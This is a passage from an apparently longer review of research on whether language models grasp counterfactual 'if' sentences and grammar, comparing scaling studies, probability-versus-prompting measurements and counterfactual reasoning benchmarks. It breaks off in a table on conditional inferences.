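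However, the model size at which the same ability appears can differ considerably between tests. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, models with about 400 million parameters did learn the meaning of constructions closely related to "let alone".

Performance on one construction in *CxMP* did not improve with model size. "She kicked at the ball" leaves open whether she hit it, while "She kicked the ball" means that she did. The models' difficulty may be partly due to the test. When native English speakers took it, a majority chose the intended answer on only 67.9% of these items, compared with 96.7% across all nine constructions. If people don't agree on the answer, the lack of improvement is weak evidence about the models.

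More training text also helped. *CxMP* followed two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, through their training. Their scores on ordinary grammar levelled off after about 50 billion tokens, but those on constructional meaning kept improving until training ended at 4 to 5 trillion tokens. A model's size doesn't change during training, so this improvement came from the additional training. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while BERT's training collection contained only a few billion words. The gap between them on counterfactuals might therefore have been smaller if BERT had been trained on more text.

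*CxMP* compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tuned models did better overall, especially on sentences about who did what to whom, such as "Anna bought Maria a gift", but worse on "let alone" and "the more, the more". Tuning could therefore have strengthened or weakened GPT-3's response to counterfactuals.

Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama models failed on some constructions, while GPT-5 handled most of them correctly. But GPT-5 had an advantage, since a version of it wrote the test sentences and the researchers used a language model to filter out unsuitable pairs. The test methods also differed, as GPT-5 chose between two written options while the Llama models were scored on probabilities. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) found that even strong models of the period, including OpenAI's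 o1, performed more than 40% worse on sentences that had the same grammatical form but different constructional meanings, which people easily tell apart.

### Connectives with invented words

Words such as "because" and "although" come closest to Li and colleagues' contrast between "if" and "because". Larger models have more world knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether they also make better use of these words. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using invented words. A reader who has never heard of wugs can infer that they are leafy vegetables from the sentence "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." The same conclusion follows from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", but there the reader has to see that the preference goes against the speaker's usual taste.

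The test has 8,880 prompts, made by putting 740 statements into 12 forms of question. Brubaker and colleagues gave them to 17 open models with 500 million to 14 billion parameters. They found no clear overall effect of size (p = 0.10) or instruction tuning (p = 0.83). Thirteen of the models scored at least five points above chance on causal words such as "because", but all 17 were at chance on words like "although".

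When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, larger models did better on every kind of connective. A typical statement was "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", followed by a question about whether mangos are fruits. A model can answer that question correctly without reading the statement. So in this test, larger models did better only when they could use knowledge of the world to answer.

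This matters for Li and colleagues' first two experiments, where information about what cats eat helps with many of the items. It matters less for Experiment 3, which uses unspecified pets, although all the models still had a baseline preference for fish. A version with invented animals and foods would be a stricter test. For example, a prompt could begin "If the daxes were blick-eaters", and the model would have to choose between blicks and another invented food.

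Brubaker and colleagues also tested for an effect of exposure by counting how often each of their 41 connectives occurs in a large collection of web text. They found no significant correlation between these counts and the models' accuracy. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of Li and colleagues' explanation, in which a model learns what a word implies just by seeing it often enough. It is weak because the counts don't separate uses of a word, such as "since" meaning "because" and "since" meaning "after".

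The largest improvement came from training on step-by-step reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, tuned on reasoning produced by the larger DeepSeek R1, scored about six points higher than its base version and eight points higher than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It still did poorly on "although". Unlike the other models, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the gain may come from that extra step rather than from a better understanding of the words.

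The lack of a size effect is also limited evidence, because all of these models are less than a tenth the size of the original GPT-3, and a p-value of 0.10 from 17 models does not rule out a modest improvement with size. The models are also a generation or more behind current models, which might do much better on "although".

### A fairer test of size

A scaling test needs models that differ in size and as little else as possible. They should share the same training text, data order, number of training tokens, tokenizer, and training objective, and none should be instruction-tuned. The Pythia models meet these conditions, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

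The test should also measure sensitivity directly instead of counting correct endings. For each of Li and colleagues' pet items, a researcher could calculate:

S = [log P(fish | if) − log P(cabbages | if)] − [log P(fish | because) − log P(cabbages | because)]

S is zero if the grammar has no effect on the model's preference, however strongly it prefers one food. S is positive when the word "if" shifts the model towards fish, even if the shift is too small to change which food it prefers. Averaging S over many templates and plotting it against model size would show whether the response to counterfactual marking grows with size. Plotting the baseline preference as well would show whether associations grow faster than that response.

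The same items could then help distinguish between the other explanations. Testing saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training would show the effect of more text at a fixed model size. Its developers also released the model after each stage of instruction tuning, which allows a comparison much like the one between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

Another useful comparison is between a large model early in training and a small one late in training, chosen so that they predict ordinary text equally well. If they have the same S, size probably helps only by making the model a better predictor in general. If the large model has a higher S, size may also help more specifically with grammar.

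The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens at GPT-3's size of 175 billion. Llama 3.1 has base versions on both sides of that size, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as were used to train GPT-3. If even the smallest version responded strongly to "if", that would suggest that GPT-3's size was not necessary, at least for a model trained on much more text.

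## Measuring by probability or by asking

Li, Yu and Ettinger compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to two endings, rather than asking it whether the pets were vegetarians. Other researchers at the time asked models questions in ordinary English, and many were far less impressed. The disagreement is clearest for text-davinci-002, the model that Li and colleagues probably used, and text-davinci-003, the one they named. One research group found these models barely better than guessing at recognising correct English, while another found them almost perfect on the same kinds of sentences.

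### Yes or no

For *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT the same question between November 2022 and February 2023: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Their 80 sentences, half of them correct, covered eight areas of grammar, including adjective order, agreement with a distracting noun nearby, and centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. Each model received every sentence ten times, for 800 answers per model.

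The models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, and they answered "yes" far more often than "no". Because half of the sentences were correct, the published accuracy and the overall share of "yes" answers together determine how often each model accepted each kind of sentence:

| Model | "Yes" to correct sentences | "Yes" to incorrect sentences | Difference (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
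| text-davinci-002 | 69.0% | 51.0% | 18.0 | 59.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.7% | 83.5% | 11.2 | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 | 57.0% |

Text-davinci-003 accepted nearly all the correct sentences, which would look excellent alone, but it also accepted about five in six of the incorrect ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to the violations, and found that they rejected incorrect sentences more often than chance only for agreement errors. Yet all three models accepted correct sentences more often than incorrect ones, by 11 to 18 points. Li and colleagues found a gap of about the same size, 15.4 points between "if" and "because", and took it as evidence that GPT-3 was sensitive to grammar.

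The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 out of ten answers to the same question differed from the model's majority answer. On incorrect sentences, text-davinci-002's previous answer didn't help predict its next one. This instability is probably partly due to the default settings, which the researchers used and under which a program doesn't always pick the most probable word. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the program chooses at random in those proportions, two answers in a row will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, although the probabilities never change. But randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's majority answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and the models still accepted most of the incorrect sentences.

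Eighty native speakers of English judged the same sentences, also ten times each. They were much better than the models at rejecting incorrect sentences, and their answers became steadier and more accurate with repetition.

Dentella and colleagues expected critics to object that the models had not understood the question. They replied that the programs normally display a warning when they can't handle a request, and none appeared. That reply is weak because a program can answer a question badly without displaying a warning. They also argued, more convincingly, that if defenders can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nothing could refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

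### What a question adds to the test

To answer the question, a model must know grammar and also connect the word "grammatical" with the right property, check a quoted sentence for it and report the result. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Such a model could know as much grammar as any other and still fail to answer correctly.

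*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) measures how much results differ between two methods. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the two verbs after the question. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

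They tested six models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judging single sentences, and picking the better sentence from a pair. Each task had a direct version and three versions worded as questions or instructions. The direct version nearly always gave the best results. The further the wording moved from ordinary next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct measurements. Among the exceptions, the two davinci models did relatively well on sentences like the archer example with one of the question formats.

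Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence, meaning what it has learned, and its answers as its performance, meaning how it uses that knowledge on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against any such distinction for language models. His reason was that a tired person can recover from a mistake with more time but a model can't, so its mistakes are failures of competence. That may be true of mistakes in the probabilities themselves, but a wrong answer about a quoted sentence isn't necessarily a failure of competence, because the sentence and the question about it are different inputs, and a model can handle one well and the other badly. Hu and Levy's main conclusion is that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammar, which is a narrower claim than their distinction and easier to defend.

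### The same grammar in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied this to Dentella's materials. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammar under test, then checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored at or near the maximum in seven of the eight areas, all except centre embedding, where people had also done badly, with 47.1% accuracy. The size of the probability gap also predicted how many people had accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. The correlations are negative because people accepted a sentence less often when the model assigned it higher surprisal (lower probability) than its partner.

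Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the official answers. Dentella's group had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as incorrect, but 43% of people accepted sentences of that type. Other sentences marked incorrect used "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers find normal.

Finally, they repeated the questions with the instruction people had seen, to answer C for correct or N for incorrect. The bias towards "yes" disappeared from every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance. Since text-davinci-003 lost its bias without becoming more accurate, the bias can't have been the whole reason for its poor answers.

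In Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, the original group objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis were theirs and that the task had changed. People had judged sentences one at a time, so the models should have to do the same. They looked for the probability cut-off that best separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, and even this was right only 60% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. The four measurements of the same two models look like this:

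| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Answering C or N | near chance | near chance |
| Best probability cut-off for single sentences | 60% | 58% |
| More probable sentence of a pair | at or near 100% in seven areas of eight | at or near 100% in seven areas of eight |

The first and third rows do not measure the same weakness, although Leivada and colleagues stress how close the figures are. The cut-off fails because the probability of a sentence shrinks with every added word, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. A long correct sentence therefore usually scores below a short incorrect one, and several of the correct sentences in this set have more than twenty words.

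Two of their other complaints are stronger. Hu and colleagues never gave the sentence pairs to people, so the label "human-like" rests on a comparison between two different tasks. They also scored some answers generously. One model was supposed to reply with C or N but answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and they counted this as correct.

The table also suggests that the dispute is as much about single sentences versus comparisons as about questions versus probabilities. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, used a version of ChatGPT from February 2023, the same month Dentella's group tested it. They also asked ChatGPT questions, but had it rate and compare 2,355 sentences from 148 grammatical contrasts. ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73% to 95% of the contrasts, depending on the test, with an overall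 estimate of 89%. This standard is easier to meet than judging single sentences correctly. In the simplest analysis of the ratings, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on a contrast if it gave the correct sentences a higher average rating than the others. A model that rates everything too highly can still meet that standard, just as a model that says "yes" too often can still say it more often for correct sentences.

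### Who deceived whom

The next study by Dentella's group, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023, later published in *Scientific Reports*), used no grammatical terms. Seven models were given short texts, each with a question about it. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models answered every question three times in one word and three times at any length. Four hundred people answered the same questions.

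On average, the seven models did no better than chance, but they ranged from Bard, which was below chance, to GPT-4, which was right 83% of the time. People averaged about 90%. Dentella and colleagues added that GPT-4 fell short of the best people, since 51 of them made no mistakes, but the top 51 out of 400 is a hard standard for a single model's average. They also suggested that models lack an operation for combining grammar with meaning. Wrong answers alone can't show that, because many different faults would produce them.

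Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, disputed the scoring, the questions and the human comparison. In one example of the disputed scoring, the text stated that Lucy and Molly had both laughed at Andrew. Asked whether anyone had laughed at him, Falcon, an open model, answered that Molly had, and the original coders marked this wrong. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 of the longer answers, and overturned a mark only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This rule changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which would raise the models' accuracy on the longer answers by 16 percentage points. For nearly two fifths of the answers, the judges didn't reach 80% agreement either way, so a precise score may not be possible.

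An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), relied on two coders and was too lenient. It defended a model's conclusion that someone had kissed Mary, partly on the grounds that Mary might have "witnessed or joined" a kiss between two other people. The survey is a real improvement on that.

Forty percent of the questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader would naturally suppose that Alice kissed Mary back, but the scoring counted this as an error. People made more mistakes on these items, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models.

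The human comparison is harder to settle. Rakshit and colleagues gave the texts to 120 new participants. Those who could look back at the text while answering were right 85.2% of the time, and those who couldn't were right 73.0% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues report that Falcon scored 76% and GPT-4 81% on one-word answers, so both did better than the people who couldn't look back and worse than those who could. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison with people who couldn't look back, because listeners can't replay what they hear. Dentella's colleague Evelina Leivada and her co-authors later replied that this handicaps people with a memory limit that models don't have. They seem to be right that people should have the whole text available when they answer, as models do, at least if the question is whether someone understands a text rather than how well they remember it.

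On that comparison, none of the seven original models matched people, although GPT-4 was only about four points behind. Two newer models that work through a problem before answering, o1-mini and GPT-5, scored higher than people in both groups.

Rakshit and colleagues also retested Llama 2, which had averaged 66% in the original study. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each question, and the right answer was more probable every time. Both tests asked the model questions, so asking can't explain its lower score in the original study. The improvement must come from other differences between the tests, such as random word choice, the length of the answers, or earlier questions left in the conversation. Rakshit and colleagues infer from the recorded answers that the original tests did leave earlier questions in.

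How the question is worded can also change which standard a model applies. Dentella and colleagues opened their paper with ten examples, most of which GPT-3 and ChatGPT misjudged. One was "More people have been to Russia than I have", which linguists call ungrammatical. When Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven of the ten, the average ratings contradicted the official labels on six. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more closely with people's when the prompt told it to answer as a linguist who studies everyday usage (0.89) than when the wording was neutral (0.60). When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with the official labels on five of the seven. Seven sentences is a very small sample, but the question "Is this grammatical?" evidently has more than one reasonable answer.

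### Cold water, cold laptops and water cold

Probability is an imperfect measure too, because many things besides grammar affect it. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested this on eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four variants of each. They measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal (its negative log-probability).

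| Final words | Type of change | Expected rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | less common | smallest | no significant rise |
| cold tears | odd thing to want | small | about the same as "water cold" in seven models, higher in one |
| cold laptops | impossible to drink | medium | largest in all eight models |
| water cold | ungrammatical | largest | below "cold laptops" in all eight models |

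They concluded that ungrammatical sentences don't produce a distinctive pattern of surprisal, so researchers can't infer from high surprisal that a model has detected a grammatical error. They compare this to judging how salty a dish is from a diner's grimace, which too much oregano could also cause.

This is right about a single sentence whose fault nobody knows in advance. It is less damaging to tests with minimal pairs, where the researcher already knows what has changed. Hu and colleagues' theory even leads one to expect the result. In simplified form, it gives these approximations:

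log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(incorrect sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(that error)

Here P(message) is how likely anyone is to express that message, and P(that error) is how likely a writer is to make that particular mistake in expressing it. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same message, so subtracting one line from the other cancels P(message) and leaves only the rarity of the error. "Cold laptops" contains no error, so its extra surprisal comes entirely from the rarity of the message.

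The theory doesn't require the first quantity to be larger than the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers reverse an adjective and noun once in 10,000 times. The reversal then adds 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, to the surprisal. If people write about craving cold water a million times as often as craving cold laptops, replacing "water" with "laptops" adds 13.8. A model that had learned both frequencies perfectly would assign a higher surprisal to the laptops than to the reversal, even though it had learned the word order.

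Leivada and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a probability gap doesn't show what caused it. A model may assign "water cold" a low probability because it has learned where English adjectives go, or only because "cold water" appeared thousands of times in its training data. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tests only one kind of grammatical error, and as they acknowledge, some of the models may have learned Spanish, in which nouns normally come before adjectives.

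Adding "laptops cold" would help explain why reversing "cold water" raises the surprisal. Few writers mention cold laptops, so a model can't have learned much about that pair of words. If reversing it raised the surprisal about as much as reversing "cold water", the model would be responding to word order in general. A much smaller rise would be better explained by familiarity with "cold water".

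Other controls deal with length and word frequency. One common score, known as SLOR, compares a sentence's probability with that of the same words taken separately:

SLOR = [log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each word alone)] / number of words

Subtracting the word probabilities avoids penalising a sentence just for containing rare words, and dividing by the number of words reduces the penalty for length. But the sentence's message still affects the score. Hu and colleagues tried SLOR and four other scores on sentences that were no longer in pairs. Even the best score ranked a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one at most about 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. The same models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the original pairs. These corrections therefore can't fully replace matching sentences for meaning. How closely the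 pairs must match is less certain. In English, the models' results fit human judgements less well when the pairs were looser, as the theory predicts, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

### What each measure supports

If a model reliably gives the correct sentence of a well-matched pair a higher probability, it is sensitive to the difference between them. The result doesn't show whether this is due to a general rule or familiar wording, or whether the model can use the difference when it answers a question. Failure on well-matched pairs is good evidence that the model lacks this sensitivity. Models can fail probability tests, as BERT did when it preferred "bird" after "A robin is not a" every time. The possibility of failure answers Dentella's worry that defenders of the models have made their claim impossible to refute, provided that the defenders accept such failures when they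 occur.

Right answers to questions show more than probabilities do, because the model has to use what it has learned. But the test needs enough questions whose right answer is "no". Otherwise a model like text-davinci-003 will pass by agreeing with everything. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, since the fault may lie in the wording, the scoring or the model's grasp of the task. They still matter to anyone who relies on the answers. For many commercial models, researchers can only ask questions. OpenAI, for example, removed access to most of the probabilities of one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

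Li and colleagues' test of counterfactuals avoids several of these problems, since the same two endings follow both contexts and a bias towards "yes" can't affect the result. If they had asked text-davinci-003 whether the pets were vegetarians, a "yes" would have meant little, since that model answered "yes" to 89% of Dentella's questions. But the two contexts differ in meaning as well as grammar, so the change in probability shows only that GPT-3 expected different endings, not that it could have said that the pets were not vegetarians or used that fact for anything else. The model Li and colleagues tested was also probably instruction-tuned, while Hu and colleagues' theory assumes a model whose probabilities reflect what people write, and they tested it only on base models. The results for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 show that a tuned model's probabilities can still contain a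 great deal of information about grammar, but they don't show how tuning affected the response to "if".

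## Other counterfactual tests, from GPT-3 to current models

Li and colleagues measured which ending GPT-3 assigned a higher probability after a counterfactual sentence. Other researchers have asked models to work something out from a supposition, and later models do far better than GPT-3 on several of those tests. The results are easy to misread because researchers use the word "counterfactual" for different things. In some tests, the model must say what would have happened if an event had gone differently. In others, researchers change the rules of a familiar task, for example by reordering the alphabet, and call the new version counterfactual because it differs from what models usually see in training. Still others test the logic of "if" sentences whose grammar is not counterfactual. None of the tests below compares a sentence with counterfactual marking to a matched sentence without it,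 so they bear on the GPT-3 result only indirectly.

### Questions about what would have happened

In 2022 Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if an event had gone differently. In an invented example of the format, a man drops a glass on a stone floor, and the question is what would have happened if he had caught it. The right answer is that the glass would have stayed whole, and the wrong answers might be that it would have shattered or that the floor would have cracked. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-3 scored more than 25% below people on CRASS.

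Later models closed most of this gap. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Chen, Peng and colleagues tested 28 models on the questions, using nine kinds of prompt. Averaged over the prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 77.8% and GPT-4 scored 85.8%. Most other models did badly, and half of the combinations of model and prompt scored 29.7% or less, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored higher still in *Orca 2* (2023), which used simple prompts without worked examples.

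Size helped, but it was not essential. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, tested base models of six sizes on a short version of CRASS. Their scores rose from 18.2% for the smallest model, with 44 million parameters, to 56.8% for Gopher. All six percentages are multiples of 1/44, so this version probably had 44 questions, of which the smallest model got 8 right and Gopher 25. Two years later, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTEVAL*, found that Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with only 3 billion parameters, could answer 91.2% of the questions:

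| Model | Score on CRASS (%) | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters (base model) | 31.0 | Chia and colleagues |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 91.2 | Chia and colleagues |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters (base model) | 56.8 | *Scaling Language Models* |
| text-davinci-003 | 77.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 85.8 | *Orca 2* |
| ChatGPT | 90.5 | Chia and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 85.8 | Chen and colleagues |
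| GPT-4 | 94.5 | *Orca 2* |

The two scores for ChatGPT differ by almost five points and the two for GPT-4 by almost nine, so the prompt and the model version clearly affect the scores. Small differences between models in the table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another at the task.

The 60-point gain from T5 to Flan-T5 probably doesn't come entirely from a better grasp of counterfactuals. Little in T5's training prepared it to answer a question by choosing from a list of options, while Flan-T5 was trained further on more than 1,800 tasks. The kind of tuning also mattered. Dolly, a 12-billion-parameter model tuned on a much smaller set of instructions, gained only 1.1 points over its base model, to reach 35.8%. A low score on CRASS, like a wrong answer to a question about grammar, can therefore reflect trouble with the format.

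CRASS tests whether a model can set aside a stated fact and follow a supposition. In the example, the glass broke, and a model that held on to this fact would choose "shattered". But CRASS is much weaker evidence about grammar, because the right answer would be the same if the question were "What happens if he catches the glass?", with no counterfactual marking. A model could ignore the difference between "caught" and "had caught" and still answer correctly. No question requires the falsity inference either, since what really happened is already in the text.

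*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also tests knowledge and calculation, with a harder set of more than 3,800 questions that crowdworkers wrote based on Wikipedia. One asks which mountain would be the highest if movements of the earth's crust lowered Mount Everest by 300 metres. The model needs the heights of Everest (8,848 metres) and K2 (8,611 metres), and has to subtract 300 from Everest's height, which leaves 8,548 metres and makes K2 the answer. Another asks when the Tokyo Olympics would have started if Covid-19 had not spread. The answer is the original date, 24 July 2020, and a model that overlooked the supposition would give a date in 2021.

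GPT-3 gave an answer that exactly matched an accepted one only 27.4% of the time, even when the prompt led it through the problem step by step. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 89.7% and 93.0% for six models. The set-ups may differ, and a model does better if it receives the relevant Wikipedia passage. But this alone would hardly explain the rise, because in 2023 the best combination of a search program and a large model reached only 51%, even on a more lenient score that gives credit for partly correct answers.

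GPT-3's low score on IfQA was also not good evidence that it missed the word "if". It could have followed the supposition and then failed to recall the height of K2, or got the subtraction wrong. The newer scores show that models can now complete every step, including applying the supposition.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another dispute about GPT-3 began with puzzles that contain no conditional sentences. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. For example, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", so "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on most of the problems.

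Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. In a 2024 paper they gave people and three GPT models the same kind of puzzle with altered alphabets. Here is an invented item, in which "k" and "n" have changed places:

a b c d e f g h i j **n** l m **k** o p q r s t u v w x y z

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what does "g h i j" change to? The solver has to notice that the last letter moves one place forward, find "j" in the list above, and take the next letter, which is "n". The answer is therefore "g h i n". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer "g h i k".

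People still did well on the altered problems, but the scores of all three models fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that Webb and colleagues had attributed to them. Webb and colleagues replied in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the altered alphabets had introduced a different difficulty, because finding the next letter in an unfamiliar list requires keeping exact track of positions, and language models of that period were poor at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems.

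The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, because the model had to know which letter to move before it could use code to move it one place along a list. It doesn't show that the models perform like humans, since the people had solved the puzzles without writing code. But neither side's evidence concerns counterfactual marking, because the prompt gives the new alphabet and an instruction to use it. Solving the puzzles doesn't require a command of "if" and "were", and even a perfect command of them wouldn't stop a model from losing its place in the list.

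*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of change to eleven tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, the answer is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that part of the models' skill was specific to the versions common in training text.

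They also checked separately whether the models had understood the altered rule, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. Models often passed these checks and still got the main task wrong. This is the clearest reason not to treat failure on an altered task as a failure to understand a supposition. A person who has just learned base 9 may also know the rule and still write 89 out of habit.

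This test resembles the one about vegetarian cats in one respect. Both measure how well an instruction or supposition in the text competes with habit. The habitual answer is "g h i k" in this test and "fish" in the cat test, and a model can respond to the text and still give it.

### The logic of "if", "must" and "might"

Logicians test conditionals more directly by asking what follows from them. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put such questions to 29 models. Suppose that if Alex finished the race, Chris did too. We can infer that Alex did not finish if Chris did not, but we can't infer anything about Alex if Chris did finish. Many people are tempted to. Holliday and colleagues used 20 examples of each pattern. They also wrote versions with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled",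 so that knowledge of the world would not help.

When the models answered immediately, the best of them, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was right 89.5% of the time on the patterns that logicians agree about. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a descendant of GPT-3, scored 57.3% and 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Their scores rose to 74.3% and 69.0% when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, so they could do more than their immediate answers suggested. GPT-4 Turbo reached 91.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

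The models also resembled people in that most of them did not infer from "If the match is struck, it will light" that the match would light if it were soaked in water and then struck. This inference is valid in elementary logic but not on the closest-worlds theory of conditionals. Models that had learned "if" only from logic textbooks might have accepted it.

They were less reliable when a sentence also contained "must" or "might". Imagine that a dog called Fido is either inside or in the garden, and nobody knows which. One question gave these premises:

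- Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden.
- It's not the case that he must be in the garden.

Many models concluded that Fido is inside. This is a mistake, because both premises are true when we don't know where he is. In another version, the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", and many of the same models correctly rejected the conclusion. Yet they also agreed that "might not" implies "it's not the case that he must". These answers are inconsistent, because if "might not" implies "not must", and "not must" implies that Fido is inside, then "might not" implies that he is inside too. GPT-4 models made this error as well. When Holliday and colleagues asked all the questions in one conversation, the leading models still contradicted themselves much of the time, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

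The hardest pattern puts one conditional inside another. Suppose that only three basketball teams can still win a tournament, and that their chances (invented here) are 80% for the Lakers, 15% for the Warriors and 5% for the Celtics. It's certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It's also likely, at 85%, that the Warriors won't win. Does it follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will? It doesn't. In the 20% of cases where the Lakers lose, the Celtics win only a quarter of the time:

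5 / (15 + 5) = 0.25

The models that did best on the other patterns all accepted this inference when they answered immediately. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, but most still accepted it surprisingly often. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that "if p then q" and "p" give "q", and overgeneralised this pattern to cases where "q" is itself a conditional.

Holliday and colleagues judged the models' answers against the philosophy and linguistics literature and did not test people. This matters for the last two examples because ordinary speakers sometimes disagree with the experts, as McHugh and Klochowicz found. People may therefore make some of the same errors as the models.

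The results also concern indicative conditionals, such as "If Mary was at the wedding", which leaves open whether she was there and so gives a reader no reason to infer that she wasn't. A model could reason perfectly with such sentences and still fail to infer from "If Mary had been at the wedding" that she was absent. It could also draw that inference and still commit every fallacy on the list.

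### What people add to a conditional

People often infer more from a conditional than it strictly means. If Mary promises Paul €50 if he mows the lawn, most listeners conclude that he won't get the money otherwise. But "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" does not suggest that there is no pizza if John isn't hungry. Linguists call the second type a biscuit conditional, after an old example about biscuits on a sideboard.

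Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how 313 people and 25 models read the two types in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The group includes Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, who had worked with Dentella on the earlier tests of GPT-3. In the critical items, the people and models read that the condition was not met: the lawn had not been mowed, or John was not hungry. They then had to say, based on Mary's words, whether Paul got the €50 or whether there was pizza in the oven. The expected answers were "no" for the money and "yes" for the pizza.

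| | "No" to the money (%) | "Yes" to the pizza (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 97.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Falcon, 7 billion parameters | 5.6 | 47.2 |

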